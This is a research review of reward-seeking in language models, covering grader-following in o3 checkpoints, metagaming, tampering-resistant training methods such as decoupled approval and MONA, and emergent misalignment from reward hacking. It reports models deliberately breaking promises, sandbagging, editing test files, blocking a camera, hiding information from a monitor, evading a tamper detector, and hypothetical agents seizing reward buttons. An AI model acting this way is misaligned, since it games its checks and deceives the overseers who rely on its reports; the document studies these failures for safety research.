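*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A grader is anything that judges the model's output, whether a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test, or a monitor after release. Most earlier writers used "reward-seeking" only for rewards in training.

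An agent that earns a lot of reward does not necessarily seek it. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of being scored. A language model could likewise learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without seeking reward. A model that does seek reward may also behave impeccably if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

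A model can also seek reward in one setting and not in another. It might think about graders when it writes code, because the work resembles its training, but just try to please the user in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI borrowed the related idea of metagaming from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is given. It can do this without seeking reward, if it notices a grader but ignores what the grader would reward. It can also seek reward without metagaming, if the scenario itself describes the grader.

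OpenAI tracked metagaming during part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of answers in which it said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though its training had included no such tests. On hard engineering problems, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming more broadly also rose. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in at least one test metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also developed its own vocabulary for oversight, including "watchers" and "scoreboard".

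The extra reasoning did not always change what the model did. In one test, the model filled in a private survey that would decide which new powers it received, and then had to give a copy to a safety board. Over training, it considered more ways someone might be checking its answers, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it began. How often a model mentions graders is therefore a poor measure of how much they influence it.

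### A number the user did not ask for

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces the conflict between user and grader to a choice between odd and even numbers. The user's instruction favours an even number, but a field elsewhere in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns reward. In a version by Højmark and colleagues with the parities swapped, the user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A copy of o3 saved late in training reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

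In the toy environment, a late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one did, and more often than the released o3, however the researchers phrased the instructions. The researchers renamed the field to test whether the hint was just so conspicuous that any capable model would use it. As training went on, the model also followed the hint more often when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", so it was responding to what the field meant. The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, after decoding it by reasoning alone.

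Warnings did not entirely stop the model from following the hint. The researchers told it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, and then, more and more emphatically, that they did not want it to. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. They then added a line stating what percentage of responses someone would check against the user's instructions. This had some effect, but the model would still follow the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught. Finally, they told it that a person would read its reasoning whenever it violated the instructions. It still followed the hint in some runs, often after concluding that the threat was a bluff.

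This is good evidence that training strengthened the model's tendency to favor whatever looks like a grader. How the model understood its situation is less clear. The prompt reads like a puzzle, and the model tended to consider nearly every possible interpretation several times, including that the researchers secretly wanted it to find the hidden field.

A prompt can also lead anyone scoring the test to count a reward-seeking model as loyal to the user. When Højmark and colleagues showed models a conflict between a grader's preference and a user's, one model chose the user's because it thought graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 also treated such a conflict as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

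### Changing what the model believes

To get around this, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before the test and left the prompt alone. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on invented documents that treat some claim as true. One of their comparisons concerns list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and for-loops, which do the same job over several lines. It works like this:

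1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks for comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands them into about 4,600 documents for each party, including blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. The researchers train a copy of the model on all these documents, about 20 million tokens (word fragments), by having it predict the next token as in pretraining.
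4. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, so that the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions.
5. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks that mention none of this, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer. If they had shown AI systems writing comprehensions to please a grader, the model might simply have copied that behavior.

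Let f be the feature, here comprehensions, and let R be the fraction of answers that have it. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

A model that follows its grader might write comprehensions 90% of the time in the first world and 10% in the second, a gap of +80 percentage points. A model that follows users just as closely has a gap of −80. If a model writes comprehensions out of habit, whatever anyone prefers, the gap is zero.

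Højmark and colleagues first tried the simpler experiment, with documents about one party at a time, but it failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might read that the grader likes comprehensions, infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Documents stating that users prefer the opposite style rule out this explanation.

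The researchers convert each rate R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), when they average over several features, because percentages get compressed near 0 and 100. A rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 on this scale, and a rise from 90% to 98% adds about 1.7.

### Models with a known target

A test on o3 cannot show whether the method works, because nobody knows o3's goals in advance. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then ran the measurement on each version, with the fictional EU regulation as a fourth party that no version was likely to give much weight.

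On short Python tasks, every version sided with the party it had learned to please. For example, when the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, the version that had learned to please graders favoured the grader by 81 points. On the other three sets of programming tasks, the method worked for two of the versions, but the version meant to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

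The researchers offer several reasons for this, including that unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the training to please users had taken hold less well than the other two. The version trained to please users had still moved toward users compared with the unmodified model. This suggests that the method can detect change, but it also means that a small gap in the grader's favour is, on its own, weak evidence of which party a model would generally put first. Comparisons between two versions of the same model are easier to trust.

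It is also unclear how closely these models resemble ones that acquire a preference over a long reinforcement learning run. These models learned their preferences from a fairly small set of examples, which probably taught them surface patterns. A preference acquired through reinforcement learning might be harder or easier to detect.

### o3 before its safety training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding-style features, six pairings of the four parties, and both directions of each preference. The features were comprehensions, the choice between single and double quotation marks, and error handling. They chose these features because nothing important depends on them.

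The average gap in the grader's favour over 14 sets of tasks grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against EU law. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about promises, and mixed on two of the other main sets.

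A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In the promise test, the model needs an editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

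| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 4.2 |

In one run in the first condition, the late checkpoint recalled from its documents that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, and that these would fail if the model kept its word. So it made the promise, planned to break it, and called this "explicit deception" in its reasoning.

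The 9% may be the more informative number, because the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise even though the leadership wanted the task finished and finishing it would also have made the tests pass. A model optimizing only for working code, or for passing whatever tests it found, should have broken the promise in both conditions. Turner's suggestion that OpenAI's model was optimizing for things like passing the tests does not fit this result well.

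The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so it may have learned nothing new from those documents. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient to the model, whichever party was supposed to want it. This is another reason to look at the gap between the two rates rather than at either rate alone.

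A second test measured whether the model would falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded solutions for passing tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues used their method to test whether the models had learned only that trick or had become more interested in graders generally.

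On short Python tasks, the gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them could not by itself explain why a model started to write its lists the way a grader liked.

The difference between the two models matches what Redwood noticed while training them, which was that gpt-oss learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly. But Kimi's small numbers are hard to interpret, because the documents were all about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean little to a model from another company. In the promise test, some of Kimi's gaps went against the grader, though with wide margins of error.

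### How much the gap can show

A gap near zero in a new model doesn't show that the model is indifferent to graders, because it may not have recalled the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Even then, some models could state the new facts when asked directly but didn't recall them while working.

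A large gap could have other causes. Documents about one party might be more persuasive than documents about another, though the researchers tried to match them in length, tone and variety. They argue that this could not explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint was given the same documents. That is mostly right, but a model that has been through more graded tasks might absorb documents about graders more easily, which would widen the gap without changing the model's preferences. The researchers examined several explanations of this sort, including better absorption and longer reasoning, and concluded that none of them accounted for the rise.

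Training on 20 million tokens of fiction also changes the model under study, and the researchers did not broadly compare the original and trained models on unrelated tasks. They usually trained one copy per condition, but they repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, and the final rates fell between 82% and 86%. This spread is small compared with the gaps they report, though any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

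The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Future models might also notice that someone has planted a belief and hide their reaction to it. Højmark and colleagues searched the models' answers in their experiments for signs that they doubted the planted beliefs, and found no clear cases.

### Signs of the grader inside the network

The evidence so far is behavioural. Anthropic has also looked inside its models for representations of the grader, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity at a given word into a short English description. These descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and Anthropic does not treat them as reliable.

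For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across its reinforcement learning and translated the model's internal activity into text at 50 random points in each. In about 5% of episodes, the translations referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. In a second check, the model was judged to be adapting its work to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, but that figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading. Anthropic does not consider either number precise.

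Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 goes further by testing whether this activity has any effect. The researchers studied a related version of the model, mainly on programming tasks where another model graded its conduct as well as its code. Awareness of a grader was common in these tasks and increased during training, but rarely appeared in the model's text. Most of it was passive, as if the model had merely noted that someone would grade its work.

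They then looked for the pattern of activity that goes with expecting a grade. They compared the network's activity on two similar sentences about an assistant writing code, only one of which mentioned that the code would be graded. They took the difference as a direction and weakened activity along it while the model worked. As a control, they did the same with a pair of sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

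When the grader direction was weakened, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or said it was following the user's instructions. The reward for its conduct also fell, and it fell most when the direction came from a sentence about using a style that exploits the judge. The substance of its solutions stayed much the same.

This test intervenes inside the network. In the CoinRun agent, the forecast of reward sat in the same network as the policy but apparently played no part in choosing its moves. In the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic studied, an internal direction that represents the grader does affect what the model writes, though the known effects so far are only on presentation. Anthropic did not test the more worrying possibility that strengthening this direction would make the model cheat more.

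Something other than the grader also influenced these habits. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of the grader dropped only modestly. Anthropic found little awareness of graders in real use inside the company.

### Reward as an end and reward as a means

A model that follows its grader might value the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking), or it might seek approval as a means to another end, such as keeping training from changing its goals (instrumental reward-seeking). Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both, because both produce the same behaviour as long as a grader is present.

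Their main experiments cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants to get through training unchanged, because they changed what the grader rewards but not what follows from the reward. Both models would write comprehensions when the grader rewards them. Weakening the grader direction in Mythos 5 has the same limitation, because both models need to represent the grader.

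A third possibility is that the model treats the grader's scores as evidence of what the developers want. The developers built the grader, so a model could reasonably take its scores as a better guide to their wishes than what the leadership says. Such a model would resemble the agent that used the visible reward to find the best lever. Setting the grader and the leadership against each other makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The experiments also leave Turner's prediction open, because they didn't give a model the chance to get reward for an undone task by interfering with the reward process.

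It might help to vary what models believe about the consequences of their scores. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that scores on a certain kind of task shape its future training, and another on documents saying that the developers record those scores and then ignore them. A model that values high scores for their own sake should pursue them in both cases, while a model that pursues them to protect its goals should stop when they don't affect its training. This would still leave some doubt, because a model that values only the rewards used in training would also stop.

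Commenters on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about how much can be learned from such crude behaviour. One thought that only a model close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker, which cares about nothing beyond the current task, would follow the hint. A schemer, or a model that wants to keep its influence after release, ought to avoid such obvious behaviour, because developers can easily train it away with methods such as inoculation prompting. On this view, the model failed a kind of honesty test, but the failure is fairly reassuring because it suggests that the model is not scheming.

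A researcher who had worked on the environment disagreed. The late checkpoint had not yet had any safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned could have bad consequences. It often convinced itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers wanted to see how cunning it could be. A model with a long-term goal might also have found that going straight for the reward worked so well in training that it no longer needed to think about why it was doing so. And it could have judged, perhaps correctly, that no company would spend heavily to retrain it over a number in a toy problem.

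The commenter still thought it would be a very bad idea for a coherent schemer to take the bait. That seems right if the schemer is also careful, so the result is some evidence against the model being a coherent, careful schemer. It is only weak evidence that the model values reward for itself, because a muddled model with several half-formed motives would also take the bait. The researcher also doubted that this checkpoint was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it was not yet good at long tasks.

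The model's own words do little to show what it values. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In one transcript that OpenAI published, it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which sounds like a short-range motive, but in the same test it also considered lying about its wish for power. OpenAI concluded that this reasoning may be hard to classify definitively as terminal or instrumental.

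Safety training makes the motive harder to see. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the test about falsified reports fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether this improvement came from better motives or from the model learning not to write down its reasoning. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, where a high score on a quiz would keep the model from release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. This third result is evidence against the view that o3 wants only a high score, since the model sometimes gave up points, apparently in part to avoid consequences for its release or its abilities.

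More recently, Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its present actions might be reinforced and so shape later models. It did so unprompted, in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models. It sometimes decided against a misaligned action because taking that action might make it more likely in future. In the forum version of the report, their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

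A model that cared only about its reward for the current task would have no use for such thoughts, because the weight update comes after that reward. They make sense for a model that wants to influence how training changes it. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but a model with other goals could reason the same way and behave well in training only to keep those goals.

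Even a model with good values could come to seek reward as a way to protect those values. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but expects the grader to prefer another. It might give the answer it expects the grader to prefer, because a low reward for honesty would gradually train its honesty away. Someone reading its reasoning could not tell whether it was protecting its honesty or wanted the reward and was rationalizing.

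## What rewards can control in each case

A developer can use rewards to influence an agent in two ways. In training, each reward leads to an update that makes some actions more likely, whatever the agent values. A developer can also promise an agent reward for doing something, but this works only if the agent wants what the developer is offering.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a bank account containing $100,000 and promises reward if the agent honestly turns this into $1 billion. *Reward button alignment*, by Steven Byrnes, uses a similar example. Suppose also that a dashboard shows the agent its balance, and an auditor decides whether the agent made the money honestly and so gets the reward. The agent might value honest profit (the task), the balance on the dashboard (the displayed score), the reward signal, or the auditor's approval.

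| What the agent values | During training | After training ends | Once it can reach the reward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest profit | Updates shape its skills and goals, but a promise adds nothing | Rewards have no hold, though it does the job anyway | It has no use for the reward, but may block updates that would change its goal |
| The balance on the dashboard | Updates work, but a promise works only if the reward will show up in the balance | Whoever controls the dashboard can steer it | It ignores the channel unless the channel feeds the dashboard |
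| The reward signal | Updates and promises both work | Promises work only if someone still pays out reward and the agent believes it | It takes the reward and leaves the job |
| The auditor's approval | Updates and promises both work, for whatever the auditor can check | Promises work as long as it expects an audit | It may deceive or pressure the auditor |

The agent that values honest profit needs no promise of reward, so the developer's control over it comes from training. If further training threatens its goal, the agent may try to protect that goal, as people sometimes do. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward function to match what they want.

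If an agent values the number on the dashboard, a developer can steer it without any training algorithm. As long as the dashboard is accurate and the agent can't change it, the agent keeps making money after the rewards stop, though it has no reason to do so honestly. Changing the number is probably easier than earning a billion dollars, and the developer loses this control once the agent can do it.

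It is harder to predict what an agent that values the reward signal will do once nobody computes a reward. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it might act as if it could still be in training, fall back on other motives, or think about what to pursue instead and reach an unpredictable answer. Such an agent also has a reason to work for a rival who credibly offers it more reward than the developer does.

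Rewards can control an agent that values approval only where its work is audited. Redwood Research compares the likely result to a Potemkin village, in which the work looks good wherever anyone checks and may be poor elsewhere. This matters most for work that is hard to check, such as AI safety research.

### A reward button

Byrnes describes a plan to connect the reward function to a physical button, tell the agent what job will earn a press, and press the button when the job is done. Byrnes calls the plan terrible but thinks people will be tempted to try it. The analysis concerns an agent that plans with a model of the world and judges its plans with a learned value function.

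To make such an agent want the button pressed, the developer has to press it a few times, because hearing about it isn't enough. Each press updates the value function, which then favours plans that lead to more presses, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make a person seek more. Byrnes adds several conditions:

- The agent already understands the world fairly well.
- It can see the press, for example on a video feed, so that training connects the reward to that event.
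- Other sources of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, are much weaker or switched off.
- The developer has a record of pressing the button when promised.

Byrnes is usually pessimistic about giving an agent a chosen goal, but he thinks this one is easy to instill because the press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward. The agent should not need millions of presses to learn it, just as a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit, including the booking and the bus route.

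Strictly speaking, this agent values the button press, an event in the reward channel, rather than the number that reaches the training algorithm. To test which of the two an agent values, someone could disconnect the button and tell the agent they had done so. An agent that valued the press would still want it at first, though it would presumably lose interest once presses stopped bringing reward.

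The plan could get a lot of work out of the agent. In Byrnes's version of the billion-dollar job, the developer withdraws the money, then spends a year looking for crimes and other "funny business" before pressing the button. The developer alone decides what counts as funny business, so the agent has a reason to ask before doing anything doubtful. The developer needs competent lawyers and accountants, but no special skill at supervising AI.

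This assumes that the agent can't get the button pressed any other way. An agent that could steal the button, manipulate the developer or send copies of itself across the internet would compare those plans with earning a billion dollars. Byrnes admits that an agent able to earn that much might well be able to do these things too. For anyone who finds the example implausible, he suggests a smaller job, such as building a successful app. If the agent took control, it might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. It would probably also want to remove anyone who could interfere.

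Byrnes considers an older way to secure the reward, from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined an agent that values secret strings of numbers. Its operators create the strings before building the agent, hand them over one at a time, and can destroy the rest if it rebels. The first string gives the agent 99% of all the utility it could ever get, the second gives 99% of what is left, and so on.

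In Bostrom's example, the agent has less than a 1% chance of losing the next string if it cooperates and at least a 2% chance if it rebels. Even ignoring every later string, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, of the remaining utility. If losing the next string means losing them all, rebellion is worth at most 0.98. The agent therefore cooperates by a narrow margin, and a slight doubt about whether the operators will hand over the strings could reverse the result. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to give an AI a utility function like this, and considers the strings only slightly better than a button on the wall.

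A developer could also use the button to gain time, by promising to press it if the agent produces a better alignment method. But the agent would gain just as much from a method that only looked convincing. The developer could have two copies of the agent debate the method and reward the more persuasive one, but both copies would gain more by working together to seize the buttons.

A commenter doubted that the agent would go on wanting the button pressed. People with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, or want a better drug, and a very capable agent might generalize in equally strange ways. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because they have other desires, and the developer would have removed those from the agent in advance. This answers the worry about quitting better than the worry about strange generalization. Byrnes accepts that nobody can reliably predict how a learned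 value function will judge unfamiliar plans, and one irreversible mistake would be enough.

### Hiding the reward

Hiding the reward button from an agent is one way to avoid creating an agent that wants the button. Byrnes describes an agent that writes an email and presses "send". The developers pause the agent, read the email, score it, and restart the agent with the reward already applied. The agent never sees a button press or a disapproving face, so the reward should attach to sending a good email.

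Hiding the reward removes an easy target, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns the right one. Language models usually see no reward number while they work, yet the late checkpoint of o3 came to favour whatever looked like a grader. Byrnes doesn't think the plan is safe and expects the agent to want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

*Reward Function Design* gives one reason for this pessimism. If a reward depends only on behaviour that people can see, a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying. If the auditor catches every forged invoice but misses forged customer reviews, training makes forged invoices less likely and, if forged reviews help profits, makes those reviews more likely. Byrnes argues that an agent trained this way will eventually learn that breaking rules is fine when nobody notices. This is less certain for current language models,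 because much of what they value may come from their training text.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Other methods leave the agent free to see its feedback but change which actions get the credit. One is decoupled approval, which *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested on agents that could tamper with their feedback. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other. Only the rated action becomes more or less likely.

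Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the program records at that step. Ordinary training therefore records 1 for working and 10 for tampering, which favors tampering. Now suppose the agent is trained with decoupled approval and does each half of the time. The extra 10 arrives half of the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, so the average recorded rating is 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Working is rated 1 higher, as in the honest ratings.

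The general proof is short. Let k be the action the supervisor rates, δ(k) the honest rating and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last term separates in this way because the program draws k independently of the action that causes the tampering. It equals zero because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own choices. Tampering therefore adds noise to training without pushing it in any direction.

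Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
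| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector had worked well on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. The last row suggests that an agent with no incentive to tamper still does so at a rate of about 6%, perhaps by bumping into the blocks. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agents optimized one step at a time, and decoupling removed most of what was left. Uesato and colleagues warn that the two changes may contribute in different proportions on other tasks.

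The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally. If tampering adds 10 only when the supervisor is rating tampering, the averages in the example become 1 for working and 5 for tampering. Working would still average higher if the agent tampered only 1% of the time, because tampering would average 0.1. The method also needs accurate ratings. In these experiments, another trained network provided them. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody had seen.

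### Approval without a long plan

In the billion-dollar job, the most worrying plans might take many steps. The agent could spend months making friends with the auditor, then hide a fraud. Ordinary training gives the early steps credit for the reward that arrives later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that connection. Their method trains the agent on

reward for this step + approval for this step

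and ignores all later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be in the long run, so the agent can still learn to carry out long projects, as long as the overseer sees why each step helps. Making friends with the auditor would earn credit only if it looked like good business at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues proved, with the same kind of causal diagram as in the work on reward tampering, that their agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval but not later ones. They then compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

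- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests.
- A language model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor didn't notice.
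- An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes.

MONA prevented the cheating in all three tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a later study, gives figures for the camera task based on data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

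That agent had ideal approval, computed from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath instead used approval that a network had learned from examples. The best of these agents also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that has trained so little and rarely finishes the task has hardly learned anything, including how to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

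The overseer also has to predict the results of a step instead of observing them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what a second, frozen model decided after reading the summary. The first model again learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, because that led the frozen model to the right answer.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes one step, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and the agent can still gain by misleading whoever approves its current action. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that MONA may reduce performance, because the agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend it for current systems.

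MONA's most important limit for this report's question is that it changes which behaviour training reinforces, and an agent may value something else. A language model that learned to want reward in earlier training could still make a long plan to get it. MONA would give that plan no extra credit, but the model might carry it out anyway.

### Treating means as ends

An overseer's approval is a forecast of later success. A developer who treats it as an ordinary reward and adds it up over time can get a very different agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small mistake of this kind can have that effect.

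The example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 points per step. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there for any number of steps or move to the goal, which gives it M points and returns it to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the developer knows the stepping stone leads to the goal and mistakenly rewards it with 1 point instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, a full round earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent that maximizes the faulty reward stays there forever, which is the worst possible result under the correct reward because it loses 1 point per step.

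This kind of mistake can arise whenever developers learn a reward function from people's choices. People often choose an option because of where it leads, but the usual learning method assumes they like it for itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps by where they lead, then with enough data the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. They mention an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward and stayed on the top rung of a ladder. Climbing the ladder was a step toward a key, but the agent could collect the learned reward there without fetching the key.

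In the billion-dollar job, a developer might reward letters of interest from customers because they lead to sales, and get an agent that collects letters and never sells anything. An agent rewarded for steps toward shutting down might likewise keep taking steps and never shut down, since shutting down would end the rewards. The theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-state example, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in practice. In that example, MONA avoids the problem if its approval is accurate, because moving to the goal gets a higher rating than staying, and the agent doesn't add up the ratings it could collect by waiting.

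### When cheating changes more than one habit

Training on a faulty reward can also affect how an agent behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on programming tasks where they could pass the tests by cheating. The models learned about the cheats from either their prompts or invented documents. Those that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

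In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026. They used Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-OSS. A model could cheat on the programming tasks in three ways: by returning an object that compared as equal to any answer, ending the program before the tests ran, or rewriting the test report to show that every test had passed.

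In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to cheat in most training runs. In another version, the prompt did not mention the cheats, but about 70,000 invented documents described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, and the GPT-OSS models did not.

In the version with documents, the four Olmo runs that learned to cheat gave misaligned answers between 15% and 65% of the time on the Frame Colleague test, but only 1.5% to 15% of the time on the other three tests. Overall misalignment rose clearly in the larger Olmo model and less clearly in the smaller one, compared with models that had the same training without the chance to cheat. In two of the models, reading the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models.

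Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorized three tricks instead of learning a general motive to cheat. Larger models, or models with a stronger sense of their own character, might generalize more. The replication supports the claim that learning to cheat can spread to other behaviour, but not that it reliably does.

### Asking for the cheating

Inoculation prompting tries to stop that spread by asking the model to cheat during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) gives the example of training a model on solutions that pass particular tests without solving the problem. The researchers add an instruction to write code that works only on the given test, and leave it out in deployment. The model can then learn from these solutions without learning to cheat when nobody has asked it to.

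The method lets one of the four agents, the one that values doing what its user asks, earn the faulty reward without changing what it values. It should work best when the instruction already makes the model misbehave, so Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions and choosing the one with the strongest effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

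The unwanted behaviour does not disappear either. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The model behaved well by default, but misbehaved when a later prompt called it evil, and to some extent when a prompt told it to write secure code.

Inoculation prompting has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues tried six variants of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, it learned to cheat with all of them, and soonest when asked to cheat. Inoculation prompts are supposed to reduce misalignment, but they produced the highest misalignment on two of the tests, though Golechha and colleagues describe their results as less clear than those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to Redwood Research, the Anthropic models also kept some misalignment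 despite inoculation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection against reward hacking as only partial.

### Giving the agent its reward

If an agent comes to want reward, the developer could provide it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares this to hunger. Wanting food doesn't make a person dangerous, but most people would steal if they had no other way to eat. A reward is only a number, so developers could give the agent nearly the maximum on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work.

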